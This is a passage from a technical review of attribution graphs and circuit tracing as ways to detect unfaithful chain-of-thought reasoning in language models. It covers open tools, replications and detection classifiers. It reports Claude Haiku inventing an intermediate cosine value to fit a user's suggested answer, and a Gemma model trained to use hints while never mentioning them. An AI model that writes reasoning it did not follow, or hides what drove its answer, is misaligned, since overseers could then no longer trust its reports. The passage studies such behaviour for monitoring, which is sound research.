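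The same mechanism helps explain a mistake Haiku made. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper.

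If Haiku had written out its reasoning before naming the paper, an ordinary graph might have shown a path from Karpathy's name through deep learning to the title. This path could have matched the written reasoning closely enough for an investigator to accept that reasoning as faithful. The graph would not have shown that the model had a tendency to say it didn't know, and that recognizing a name had overridden it. Such a suppressed tendency could be the most important thing missing from a confident chain of thought.

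Hint tests have the same problem because they detect omissions. A graph may show that the model used a hint, but it can't easily show why the model didn't mention it. Perhaps nothing in the model promoted a mention, or perhaps something did and other features suppressed it. Suppression would seem more like concealment, but the two cases could look the same in an ordinary graph.

An investigator could also compare the prompt with a similar one on which the model does mention the hint, and check which features are active only on the second. But choosing the second prompt requires some idea of what to look for, which removes much of the advantage graphs have over guessing and testing. Without a good pair of prompts, there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider. Ameisen and colleagues suggest narrowing them down to those that would become active if one removed a single other feature,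 but that would still take many experiments per prompt.

### One token at a time

Each graph explains one token and treats the text before it as given. In the cosine problem, a graph for Haiku's final answer of 4 would probably show the model multiplying 5 by 0.8, just as it wrote. An investigator who computed only this graph could easily conclude that the chain of thought was the model's actual reasoning. But the model worked backward when it wrote the 8, and the graph for the final answer takes the 0.8 as given. The investigator would need a separate graph for the 8 to discover the backward work.

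A long chain of thought can therefore require many graphs. At the prices Patel and colleagues report for labeling and grouping features with a language model, annotating a graph for each token of a 1,000-token chain would cost about $50 to $600. This is affordable for an important case, but someone would still have to connect the annotated graphs. Patel and colleagues didn't have to do this because their 1,000 graphs came from separate Wikipedia prompts.

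Researchers usually trace only part of the text. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph per reasoning step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens to get a compact graph for each sentence. Partial tracing makes the work manageable but may leave out the token where the model departed from its stated reasoning.

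Attribution graphs have also been limited to short texts. As of 2025, Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled their method beyond about a hundred tokens, which they attribute partly to engineering and partly to longer prompts producing more complicated graphs. Open tools have had similar limits. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which traced the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on a single graphics processor, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 features per graph. Reasoning models often produce chains of thought many times longer than these prompts.

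The longest text in a published feature graph seems to be a 14-turn conversation in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), in which a model at first refused and eventually produced repetitive nonsense. The method averages the model's activity over each turn, so a feature describes a whole message rather than a single token. The graph links the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override AI safety rules, and links that feature to others for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This is a plausible account of how the conversation went wrong, but averaging removes the kind of detail that exposed the false cosine, because a feature for an entire message can't be used to explain why one digit in it was an 8.

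Other methods are designed for much longer texts but trace less of the computation. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more efficient way to analyze attention patterns, since traditional techniques need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens. This analysis can show which parts of a long text the model attended to, but not what it did with the information. One could use it to choose a few passages and then compute feature graphs for those.

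### One run of the model

A graph also describes a single run of the model, so it can't show that the model generally works the same way. Haiku worked backward on the cosine problem but not on the square root problem, although the two prompts are very similar. Neither graph alone is enough to judge whether Haiku's stated mathematical reasoning is generally its actual reasoning.

Comparing graphs across prompts is hard because features are often narrower than the steps an investigator cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some. Features also became less general as the dictionary got larger. Two graphs may therefore have no features in common even if the model did much the same thing both times.

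In principle, transcoders also offer a more general view, because the weights between features don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used these weights successfully to study addition, where features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. In most other areas, they found the weights hard to understand. Some large weights appear to be interference with no real role in the model, and the weights also leave out interactions that depend on attention.

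## Open tools and independent replications

Most of the graphs described so far come from Claude models, which outsiders cannot trace because Anthropic keeps the weights private. In May 2025, two months after publishing the method, the company released circuit-tracer, a free library that applies it to open-weight models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the library as Anthropic Fellows, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Other groups have since used it, or written their own versions, to check whether the results hold elsewhere.

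### From prompt to graph

The user loads a model in circuit-tracer by naming the model and a set of transcoders for it. One more line of code computes the graph for a prompt. Hanna and colleagues also let the user trace the difference between two tokens, which could help in checking a chain of thought. In the cosine problem, for example, one could ask why the model preferred an 8 to a 7. Features that promote digits in general would then mostly cancel out.

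The library prunes the graph using thresholds the user chooses and opens it in a browser. Clicking on a feature shows its strongest connections and the passages that activate it. Users can label features and group them into supernodes. The page's URL stores the annotated circuit, so users can share their interpretation by sending a link.

To intervene, the user specifies a feature's layer, token position and number, and sets its new activity. The library runs the model with this change and returns the new probabilities, or continues generating text with the change in place. It uses iterative patching by default. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph, so someone who wants to test a graph the way Anthropic did has to change the setting.

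Neuronpedia, a website by Decode Research, lets people generate attribution graphs for a few small models without writing code. It also labels the features with a language model and supports interventions. By August 2025, users had generated over 7,000 graphs. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, independently released another library, Attribute, which supports cross-layer transcoders. A second implementation is useful because the same programming mistake is unlikely to occur in both.

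### Which models an outsider can trace

Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced a version that works with any language model in Transformers, a widely used software library. But the user still needs transcoders for every layer of the model. For version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues list these:

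| Model | Parameters | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 2 | 2 billion | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | Per-layer; cross-layer with 524,000 features |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion | Per-layer |
| Google's Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | Per-layer |
| OpenAI's GPT-OSS | 20 billion | Cross-layer |

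The last three rows matter most for studying written reasoning. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS are reasoning models, and the Gemma 3 transcoders cover both the base models and the versions trained to follow instructions. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that circuit-tracer could also load the transcoders that Meta researchers had trained for *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. The adapters from the case study of the word "Wait", which were trained on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, can be downloaded from Hugging Face.

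The Gemma 3 transcoders belong to Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) believes is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. For attribution graphs, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the transcoders with skip connections, which add a direct linear path from a layer's input to its output. It also suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000 if computation is limited, because tracing larger models requires a lot of it. The smaller set is less likely to include a feature for a specific concept, so a step in the model's reasoning may be harder to find.

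The recommendation to use skip connections conflicts with one earlier result. In the August 2025 joint review by five organizations, Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections made transcoders for GPT-2 more accurate but generally lowered the replacement score. They suspect that the skip connections, which are linear, pass errors from one layer to the next. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, transcoders with skip connections did better overall than ordinary per-layer transcoders, so skip connections may help in newer models.

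Neuronpedia last updated its circuit tracer in April 2026, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Later posts, up to October, introduce other tools, such as natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens.

### Memory and storage

Tracing Gemma 2 2B requires a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory, which Google offers free through Colab. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models. The transcoders often take up much more space than the model, so the library keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed.

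Training new transcoders is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the activations of Llama 3.2 1B on a billion tokens takes over 130 terabytes. The model has 16 layers, and for each one a transcoder needs the 2,048 numbers that go into the MLP and the 2,048 that come out. At two bytes per number, that makes

$$16 \times 2 \times 2048 \times 2 \approx 131{,}000 \text{ bytes per token}$$

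or about 131 terabytes for a billion tokens. Most researchers avoid this by storing a million or more tokens at a time and replacing them as training uses them up. For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes, more than 800 times as much.

The joint review also compared kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones with about the same number of parameters, but the difference wasn't dramatic. The reviewers recommend training a transcoder to use five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

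In another trial, they trained the transcoders for all layers together to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This reduced a standard measure of the difference between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model that predicts the original's output better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

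### Texas and Spanish in Gemma

Hanna and colleagues used circuit-tracer to repeat two of Anthropic's experiments on Gemma 2 2B. In the first, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph again contained Texas features. They multiplied the activity of these features by −4 and set California features, found with a prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original activity. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The second most likely was "San", which begins the names of several Californian cities.

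The second experiment tested whether Gemma represents the meaning of an answer separately from its language, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The prompt was "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", which Gemma normally continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When the researchers set the Spanish features to −2 times their activity, Gemma switched to English but still wrote about basketball, continuing with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

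These results show that the method works on a model from another company. They aren't fully independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen co-wrote the paper. But anyone can rerun the experiments, and Birardi and Paulo later used the same open model for experiments on other states.

### A different picture of "greater than"

GPT-2 can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023 Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together roughly follow a general rule of promoting years after the starting year and suppressing earlier ones. The interpretability company Goodfire wanted to see whether an attribution graph would reveal the same mechanism. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and a graph for the 1711 prompt.

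The graph contained useful features, but they looked more like rough heuristics than a rule. The feature that contributed most to the answer 18 promotes numbers above 12, and especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. One fairly influential feature promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

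The most surprising feature was a parity detector, which promotes even numbers when the starting year is odd, even though the task doesn't call for an even number. In ordinary text, this feature is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, such as "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites that also applies to odd and even.

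This picture may differ from the earlier one for at least two reasons. Goodfire chose its features from a graph for a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined results from many prompts, which would tend to weed out special cases. Or the transcoder may have split a general mechanism into narrow features because its training rewards sparsity. The joint review describes this splitting as a likely reason for the narrowness.

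Goodfire also found that a feature's measured effect on the answer often doesn't match the role suggested by the passages that activate it. It warns that this measure, designed for a model's own neurons, may not work well for cross-layer features. Intervening on the features would help settle which account is closer to how GPT-2 works.

The disagreement matters for judging a model's explanations. Suppose a model wrote that it chose 1740 because a war can't end before it begins. The neurons found in 2023 would suggest that the model does apply that rule, while Goodfire's graph would suggest that it uses a collection of shortcuts that usually give the same result.

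### What small models show

According to the joint review, the reimplementations reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. The graphs generally made sense, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret others. The mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, partly because small models can do less, so researchers have to study simpler behavior.

A typical example from Llama 3.2 1B uses the fragment "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" can be either the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". The graph contained features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence. Intervening on such features changed how the model continued.

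Rhyming is another case, like Goodfire's graph, where it is hard to tell whether the mechanism is untidy or only the description of it. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", models use some features for the exact rhyme and others that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". The reviewers don't know whether the model really combines these partial matches or whether the transcoder has split up a single rhyme feature.

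### Circuits made of neurons

If transcoders require a lot of compute and may distort the mechanism, it would be better to do without them. Researchers from Transluce, an AI research organization, and Stanford University tried to do so in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, published in January 2026. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are, for two reasons.

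One reason is that the comparisons used the wrong numbers. In Llama models, an MLP layer computes

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries of two vectors and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The entries of $h$ are the activities of the individual neurons. Earlier work had used the entries of the layer's output, in which $W_{\text{down}}$ has already mixed the neurons together. Switching to $h$ made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

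The other reason is the method for estimating how much each neuron matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's activity in small steps and averages its effect, which is slow and can be imprecise. The researchers used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. Like the local replacement model, RelP holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed. It also treats SiLU as multiplication by a constant, the factor by which SiLU scaled its input on that prompt.

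After these changes, the only nonlinear operation left is the product of the two terms in $h$. Doubling the input $x$ would quadruple this product. As a result, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding up the results counts every neuron's activity twice:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i} = 2h_j$$

RelP therefore halves the gradient at this point, so the contributions add up to the right total.

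The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like" rather than "likes". The researchers ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and then tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. They kept these neurons as they were and set all the others to their average activity. With $m$ for how strongly the model prefers the right verb, the score is

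$$\frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{all averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all averaged})}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's whole preference. The reverse test averages out the circuit and keeps the rest, and its score should be close to 0. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, and sparse autoencoder features did no better with circuits of the same size. Tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported this conclusion.

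The researchers then repeated Anthropic's capitals study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 50 questions. For the question about Dallas, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's graph: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. For instance, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states.

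The researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions by changing the activity of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group.

This is probably the strongest replication of the Texas step, because the team, the model and the units of analysis all differed. But the neurons were selected partly by hand, and someone who already knows the six groups will find it easier to pick neurons that fit them. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by automating the grouping and the descriptions. Its software groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and make the same answers more or less likely. It recovered an interpretable circuit for the same questions.

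They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict a group's behavior. Automatic descriptions did about as well as human ones at predicting which words in the prompt a group responds to, with an average correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.78 for human descriptions. The automatic descriptions did better at predicting effects on the answer, at 0.81 compared with 0.65. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because the software generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best.

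### Are transcoders still necessary?

The neuron-basis study shows that one can compute a useful graph without transcoders, at least for simple tasks. That is a big advantage for outsiders, who could trace a new open-weight model on the day of its release. A neuron graph also avoids error nodes.

The neuron-basis study's main benchmark compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders, so it doesn't show that transcoders are no better than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse, though the study points out that they didn't try replacing transcoders with neurons in an otherwise identical gradient-based method. The benchmark measures how few units are needed to preserve a behavior, not how easily a person can understand them. One neuron in the "Dallas" group, for example, responds mainly to Houston. The study also says that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still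 has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

For checking a chain of thought, it seems sensible to use both neuron and transcoder graphs. If a step appears only in the neuron graph, the transcoder may have missed it. If it appears only in the transcoder graph, it may be an artifact, or the model may have spread it over too many neurons for a reader to recognize.

### Has anyone repeated the backward reasoning?

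The Texas step has the best support outside Anthropic, since several teams have found it in at least two open models. The neuron-basis study also analyzed two tasks that Anthropic had studied in Haiku, two-digit addition and antonyms in several languages, and found comparably interpretable circuits.

The replicated findings do not include the cosine problem, in which Haiku worked backward from the user's answer. In November 2025 Hanna and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet used circuits to study unfaithful chains of thought systematically. No published graph yet seems to show an open model working backward from a suggested answer.

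In the closest attempt, *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to be unfaithful, using reinforcement learning to make it follow hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model got 98% of the questions right with hints and 38% without, and its chain of thought never mentioned a hint. They then applied cross-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind had trained on the original model. Reinforcement learning had presumably added new computation wherever these transcoders failed to reproduce the retrained model's activity.

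Most of the new computation was in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt tested. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.971. Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model hides hints in the same way regardless of what the hints say. But the correlation could be just as high if most of the change had nothing to do with hints. They acknowledge that the part specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change, and that they couldn't separate reading a hint from harmless changes in format.

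Other work has found similar behavior in open models without using attribution graphs. *Catching rationalization in the act* detected it with probes. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has often computed its answer before it starts reasoning. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards a wrong answer, it sometimes made false claims to support that answer. This behavior resembles the invented cosine, but the experiment doesn't show the steps that produced the false claims.

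A direct replication now looks feasible, because the prompt is short and there are transcoders for instruction-tuned models of up to 27 billion parameters. One could first ask each model for floor(5cos(23423)) with different suggested answers, and look for a model that always writes one fifth of the suggestion as the cosine. This step needs no transcoders. One could then compute a graph for the first digit of the false cosine and test it by replacing the features for the user's 4 with features for 3. If no open model showed the behavior, that would be weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right about Haiku.

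### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights or the transcoders it trained on the model. Outsiders with access to the model can vary the answer the user suggests and see whether the cosine value the model writes changes, which tests most of the evidence for backward reasoning. They can also judge whether the labels in Anthropic's published graphs fit the features.

Outside researchers can't compute new attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude models, repeat the interventions or check whether a different transcoder would give the same result. They also can't choose their own prompts to trace, so they can't verify that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. Anthropic's account of the two graphs in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card doesn't include interventions, and outside researchers can't run them either.

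## Using graphs to flag unfaithful reasoning automatically

Reading attribution graphs by hand is too slow to check large numbers of chains of thought. Lindsey and colleagues asked whether unfaithful reasoning produces a pattern in the graphs that recurs across prompts. If it does, a classifier could learn the pattern and check thousands of chains. Researchers have since trained several classifiers on attribution graphs, but mostly to detect mistakes, which is easier because one can check whether an answer is right.

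### Detecting wrong steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, published by Meta researchers in October 2025, introduced circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct work through Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They used per-layer transcoders to compute an attribution graph for each written step, then reduced each graph to measurements. These include how many features are active in each layer, how active they are, how much influence the error nodes have, how densely the nodes are connected, and how uncertain the model is about the next token. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

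A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was correct. For the Boolean and arithmetic problems, a program also checked that the expression still had the right value after the step, and the researchers kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a chain, because it is unclear whether a later step that calculates validly from a wrong number should count as correct.

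The main score is the AUROC, which is how often the classifier rates a randomly chosen incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Wrong steps | AUROC, CRV | AUROC, best other method | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37% |
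| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 80% |

CRV beat every other method on all three tasks, but it raises a lot of false alarms. About 66 of every 1,000 GSM8K steps are wrong, and catching 63 of them with CRV would mean also flagging about 740 correct steps.

The other methods included probes on the model's internal activity, which scored only 53% to 56%. For two of the three tasks, the best layer to probe was the token embedding, which comes before the model has computed anything. Probes have done much better at related tasks, such as predicting rationalization, so a better probe might narrow the gap.

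It is also unclear what the classifier detects. The researchers computed each graph at the last token of a finished step, so it shows how the model predicts what comes next, not how it produced the wrong number. They also computed graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being classified. The AUROC fell to 86.0% for arithmetic but stayed at about 70% for GSM8K. This suggests that the classifier partly recognizes when the model is likely to make a mistake. For example, a step late in a long chain may be more error-prone, and the longer text before it also affects the graph. CRV kept its lead among arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, which is some evidence against this explanation. A baseline that used only the step's position would be a better test.

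The signature of a mistake doesn't carry over well from one task to another. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, worse than a simple measure based on the model's output. One trained on GSM8K scored 45.8% on Boolean problems, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well on arithmetic and GSM8K as classifiers trained on each task separately, but the Boolean score fell from 75.9% to 65.2%. A classifier can therefore learn several signatures at once, but the researchers found no general one.

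They also corrected two of the model's mistakes, each by changing the activation of one feature. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers found a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model evaluated −(5 + 4 × 9) as −1 − 41 = −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead.

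These repairs show that a flag can lead a person to a feature that matters. They are weaker evidence that the classifier found the cause of the mistake, because suppressing a multiplication feature tends to stop a model from multiplying, whatever caused it to multiply. The researchers call this a proof of concept and don't report how often such repairs succeed.

### Wrong is not the same as unfaithful

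CRV predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it describes what the model did. It should therefore flag a mistaken step even if the step is faithful. It would probably also miss unfaithful steps that are correct, such as Haiku's statement that 5 × 0.8 ≈ 4, which it wrote after working backward from the user's answer.

One dataset gives an idea of how much the two properties overlap. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, collected 1,183 chains of thought from four models and had people label each one as faithful or unfaithful:

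| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

A perfect detector of wrong answers would flag 393 of these chains, but only 204 of those are labeled unfaithful. It would also miss 185 other chains that are labeled unfaithful. So even a much better version of CRV would detect unfaithfulness poorly, at least as these annotators understood it.

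### Comparing the circuit with the text

In May 2026, *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* introduced CIE-Scorer, which is meant to detect unfaithfulness itself. The idea is that a graph of the model's internal computation should resemble a graph of the written reasoning if the reasoning is faithful. The method has five steps:

1. Select a few tokens in each sentence. The software drops the tokens that the model was most certain about. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, has the model finish the sentence again, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. It keeps the tokens that score highest on a combination of uncertainty and effect.
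2. Trace a small circuit for each sentence, starting from the last selected token and including only features at the selected tokens.
3. Represent each sentence by two vectors. A neural network compresses the circuit into the internal vector. The external vector is the average of the model's activity in layer 15 over the sentence, which a second small network adjusts.
4. Build an internal and an external graph, each with one node per sentence. Every sentence has an edge to the next one, and further edges to later sentences with similar vectors.
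5. Measure the distance between the two graphs, and flag the chain if it is above a threshold.

The distance is called the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance. It is the cost of the best possible matching between the sentences of the two graphs, where a sentence can also be divided among several partners. A matching costs more if partners have different vectors. It also costs more if two sentences have a strong link in one graph but their partners have a weak link in the other. With $X$ for the vectors, $A$ for the links and $\pi_{ik}$ for how much of sentence $i$ the matching assigns to sentence $k$, the distance is

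$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \left[\alpha\,\big(A_1(i,j) - A_2(k,l)\big)^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert X_1(i) - X_2(k)\rVert^2\right]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the links relative to the vectors.

This method compares what the model did with what it wrote only indirectly. The external graph comes from the model's own activity while it processes the text, not from what the text says. The links in the internal graph come from sentence order and similarity, so they don't show whether the model used the result of one sentence in another. Most importantly, training teaches the two networks in step 3 to make the distance small for chains that people labeled faithful and large for chains they labeled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that a chain resembles the ones people labeled unfaithful, and its text may or may not match the model's computation.

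The paper also reports that the distance is smallest for faithful chains, but this is what the training rewards.

### Results on FaithCoT-Bench

The researchers tested CIE-Scorer on chains from Llama 3.1 8B in the four parts of FaithCoT-Bench: logic puzzles (LogicQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), algebra problems (AQuA) and difficult biomedical questions (HLE-Bio). The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a method catches most of the unfaithful chains and most of the chains it flags are unfaithful. The scores in the last column come from Shen and colleagues' own tests of Faithful-Judge, a language model that reads the whole chain but has no access to the other model's internal activity.

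| Dataset | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Faithful-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 60.8 | Out of memory | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 71.5 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 72.8 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 79.7 | Out of memory | 79.2 |

The CIE-Scorer paper claims the best results on all four datasets, but it doesn't compare CIE-Scorer with Faithful-Judge, which the same lead author, Xu Shen, had already tested for the benchmark. Faithful-Judge scores much higher than CIE-Scorer on LogicQA and slightly lower on TruthfulQA and HLE-Bio. On AQuA, it has a lower F1 but higher accuracy (82.0% versus 77.0%). The benchmark has only 78 questions for HLE-Bio and 100 for each of the other three datasets, so a difference of a point or two means little.

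CIE-Scorer also had an advantage over the judge because only CIE-Scorer was trained on the benchmark's labels. The evaluation lacks an obvious baseline, a simple probe trained on the same labels and layer 15 activity, so we can't tell how much the circuits contribute. They may contribute something, since removing the network that encodes them lowered average accuracy from 75.5% to 65.5%.

The savings in time and memory are clearer. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and needed about half the memory. It ran 68% faster on TruthfulQA and 47% faster on AQuA, and it could process the two datasets on which CRV ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip.

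CIE-Scorer transfers well between some datasets and poorly between others. A version trained on HLE-Bio did slightly better on LogicQA than the version trained on LogicQA, and one trained on TruthfulQA reached about 90% of that version's F1. But when either the training or the test data came from AQuA, the F1 was mostly less than half of what training on the test dataset gave. For detecting unfaithfulness in algebra, that is about as good as guessing. CIE-Scorer therefore doesn't seem to rely on a general signature of unfaithful reasoning, if one exists.

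### Who decided which chains were unfaithful?

Two annotators, whom Shen and colleagues describe as experts in language-model reasoning, judged whether the chains of thought were faithful by reading them. They saw the question, the chain of thought and the answer, but nothing about the model's computation, which Shen and colleagues call unobservable. They looked for signs of unfaithfulness in the text, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, and arguments that support only the chosen option.

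Flaws such as skipped steps are mostly signs of a bad argument. A model that skips a step in writing may have skipped it in its layers too, in which case the chain is faithful. An unfaithful explanation can also read well. Haiku explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying a 1, and an annotator would probably accept this, but the attribution graph shows no carrying.

Some of the published labels are hard to defend even as judgments about the text. One question asks what "coma" originally stood for. The model traced the word to a Greek word for deep sleep, concluded that it didn't stand for anything, and chose that option, which is correct. The annotators labeled the chain unfaithful because they said it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but the chain contains no reversal. For another chain, the only reason they give is that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

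The annotators agreed closely, with a κ between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the domain, but this was measured after they had discussed their differences and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. Two people who apply the same guidelines to the same text can also agree and both be wrong about the model's computation.

Faithful-Judge probably does so well because its instructions describe the same kinds of unfaithfulness as the annotators' guidelines, and it reads the same text they did. A method that detected the model's true computation perfectly would lose points whenever the annotators were wrong, so this benchmark can't show whether looking inside the model helps. Shen and colleagues planned to use circuit analysis to test whether their textual signs of unfaithfulness match the model's actual decision process. CIE-Scorer instead uses the annotators' labels to train its interpretation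 of the circuits.

Hint tests give better labels, because a changed answer is evidence about what influenced the model, but the labels still depend on who judges the chains of thought. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, Young found that one automatic judge rated 97.3% of the chains faithful, while another rated only 53.9% of the same chains that way. For hints hidden in grading code, the two judges differed by only 2.9 percentage points. A classifier trained on one judge's labels would learn that judge's standards.

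A fairer test of graph-based detection would use chains of thought whose causes have been established by experiment. Researchers could vary the user's suggested answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did in their cosine example, and label a chain unfaithful if its supposedly independent intermediate results change to fit. They would need to include chains where the prompt contained a hint that the model didn't use, since otherwise the classifier could succeed by detecting the hint alone. They should also test the classifier on kinds of hint absent from its training data. These labels would cover only one type of unfaithfulness, but they would be based on the model's behavior rather than the quality of its prose.

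### Other graphs with similar names

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, classified attribution graphs from models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They traced transcoder features and combined them by token, so each edge shows how much one token influenced another. In Llama 3 8B, the graphs for correct answers had longer paths and spread influence over more tokens, while wrong answers depended more on a few tokens. A classifier trained on these graphs was 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right.

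They call the wrong answers "unfaithful", but another language model labeled the answers for correctness, so their classifier, like CRV, detects mistakes. They also used the graphs to design a change to the model's attention that strengthened its focus on the question and weakened its early focus on the documents. This raised accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions whose documents included misleading passages.

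Other papers use "attribution graph" or similar terms for graphs that contain no internal features. In Walker and Ewetz (2025), *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the response, and an edge estimates how much an earlier token influenced a later one. They say this doesn't directly interpret the model's internal computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how written steps influence one another and also doesn't examine internal mechanisms. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) bases a measure of faithfulness on a graph of which written steps support which others in meaning.

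Graphs of influence between tokens could still help flag suspicious chains of reasoning, for example by showing that the user's 4 influenced the 8 in the cosine problem.

### What to do with a flag

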